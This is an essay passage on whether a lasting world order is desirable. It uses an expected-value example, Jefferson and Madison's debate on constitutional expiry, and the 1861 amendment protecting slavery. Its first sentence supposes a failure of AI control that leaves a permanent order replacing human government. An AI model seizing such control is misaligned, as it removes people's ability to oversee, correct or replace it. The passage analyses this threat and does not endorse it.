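If control did fail, the order that replaced human government might last a very long time. It would have the stored goals and ageless officials that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, and nobody could change them.

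### Lasting and being worth keeping

People usually praise durability because they have in mind a government they like. Suppose a world order has a 70 per cent chance of turning out well, which is worth 1 a year, and a 30 per cent chance of turning out badly, which is worth −3 a year. If the order is certain to last a thousand years, its average value is −200. If people can replace a bad order after fifty years, but this openness to change means a good one lasts only two hundred, the average is 95. In this example, the replaceable order is the better choice even though it gives up most of the benefits of a good outcome, because the permanent one would make a bad outcome permanent too.

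If the order instead had a 90 per cent chance of turning out well, the permanent version would be worth more than the replaceable one, 600 against 165. Someone confident in the founders should therefore want their order to last. But the founders will always be more confident than anyone else, and a conqueror doesn't have to persuade the others. The calculation also assumes that a bad order can be replaced without much harm. If breaking up a world union led to a nuclear war, the ability to break it up might be worth nothing.

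Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In 1789 he wrote to Madison that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, a figure he had worked out from tables of life expectancy. Madison replied that a government which kept lapsing would invite struggles for power and would never gain the respect that comes with age. Both had a point, and the American constitution falls between their positions, since people can amend it but only with difficulty.

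A bad permanent rule can look reasonable to those who propose it. In 1861, two thirds of each house of Congress backed an amendment offered to the slave states and meant to prevent a war. If the South had trusted it, the union might have lasted without a war, and the constitution would have protected slavery.
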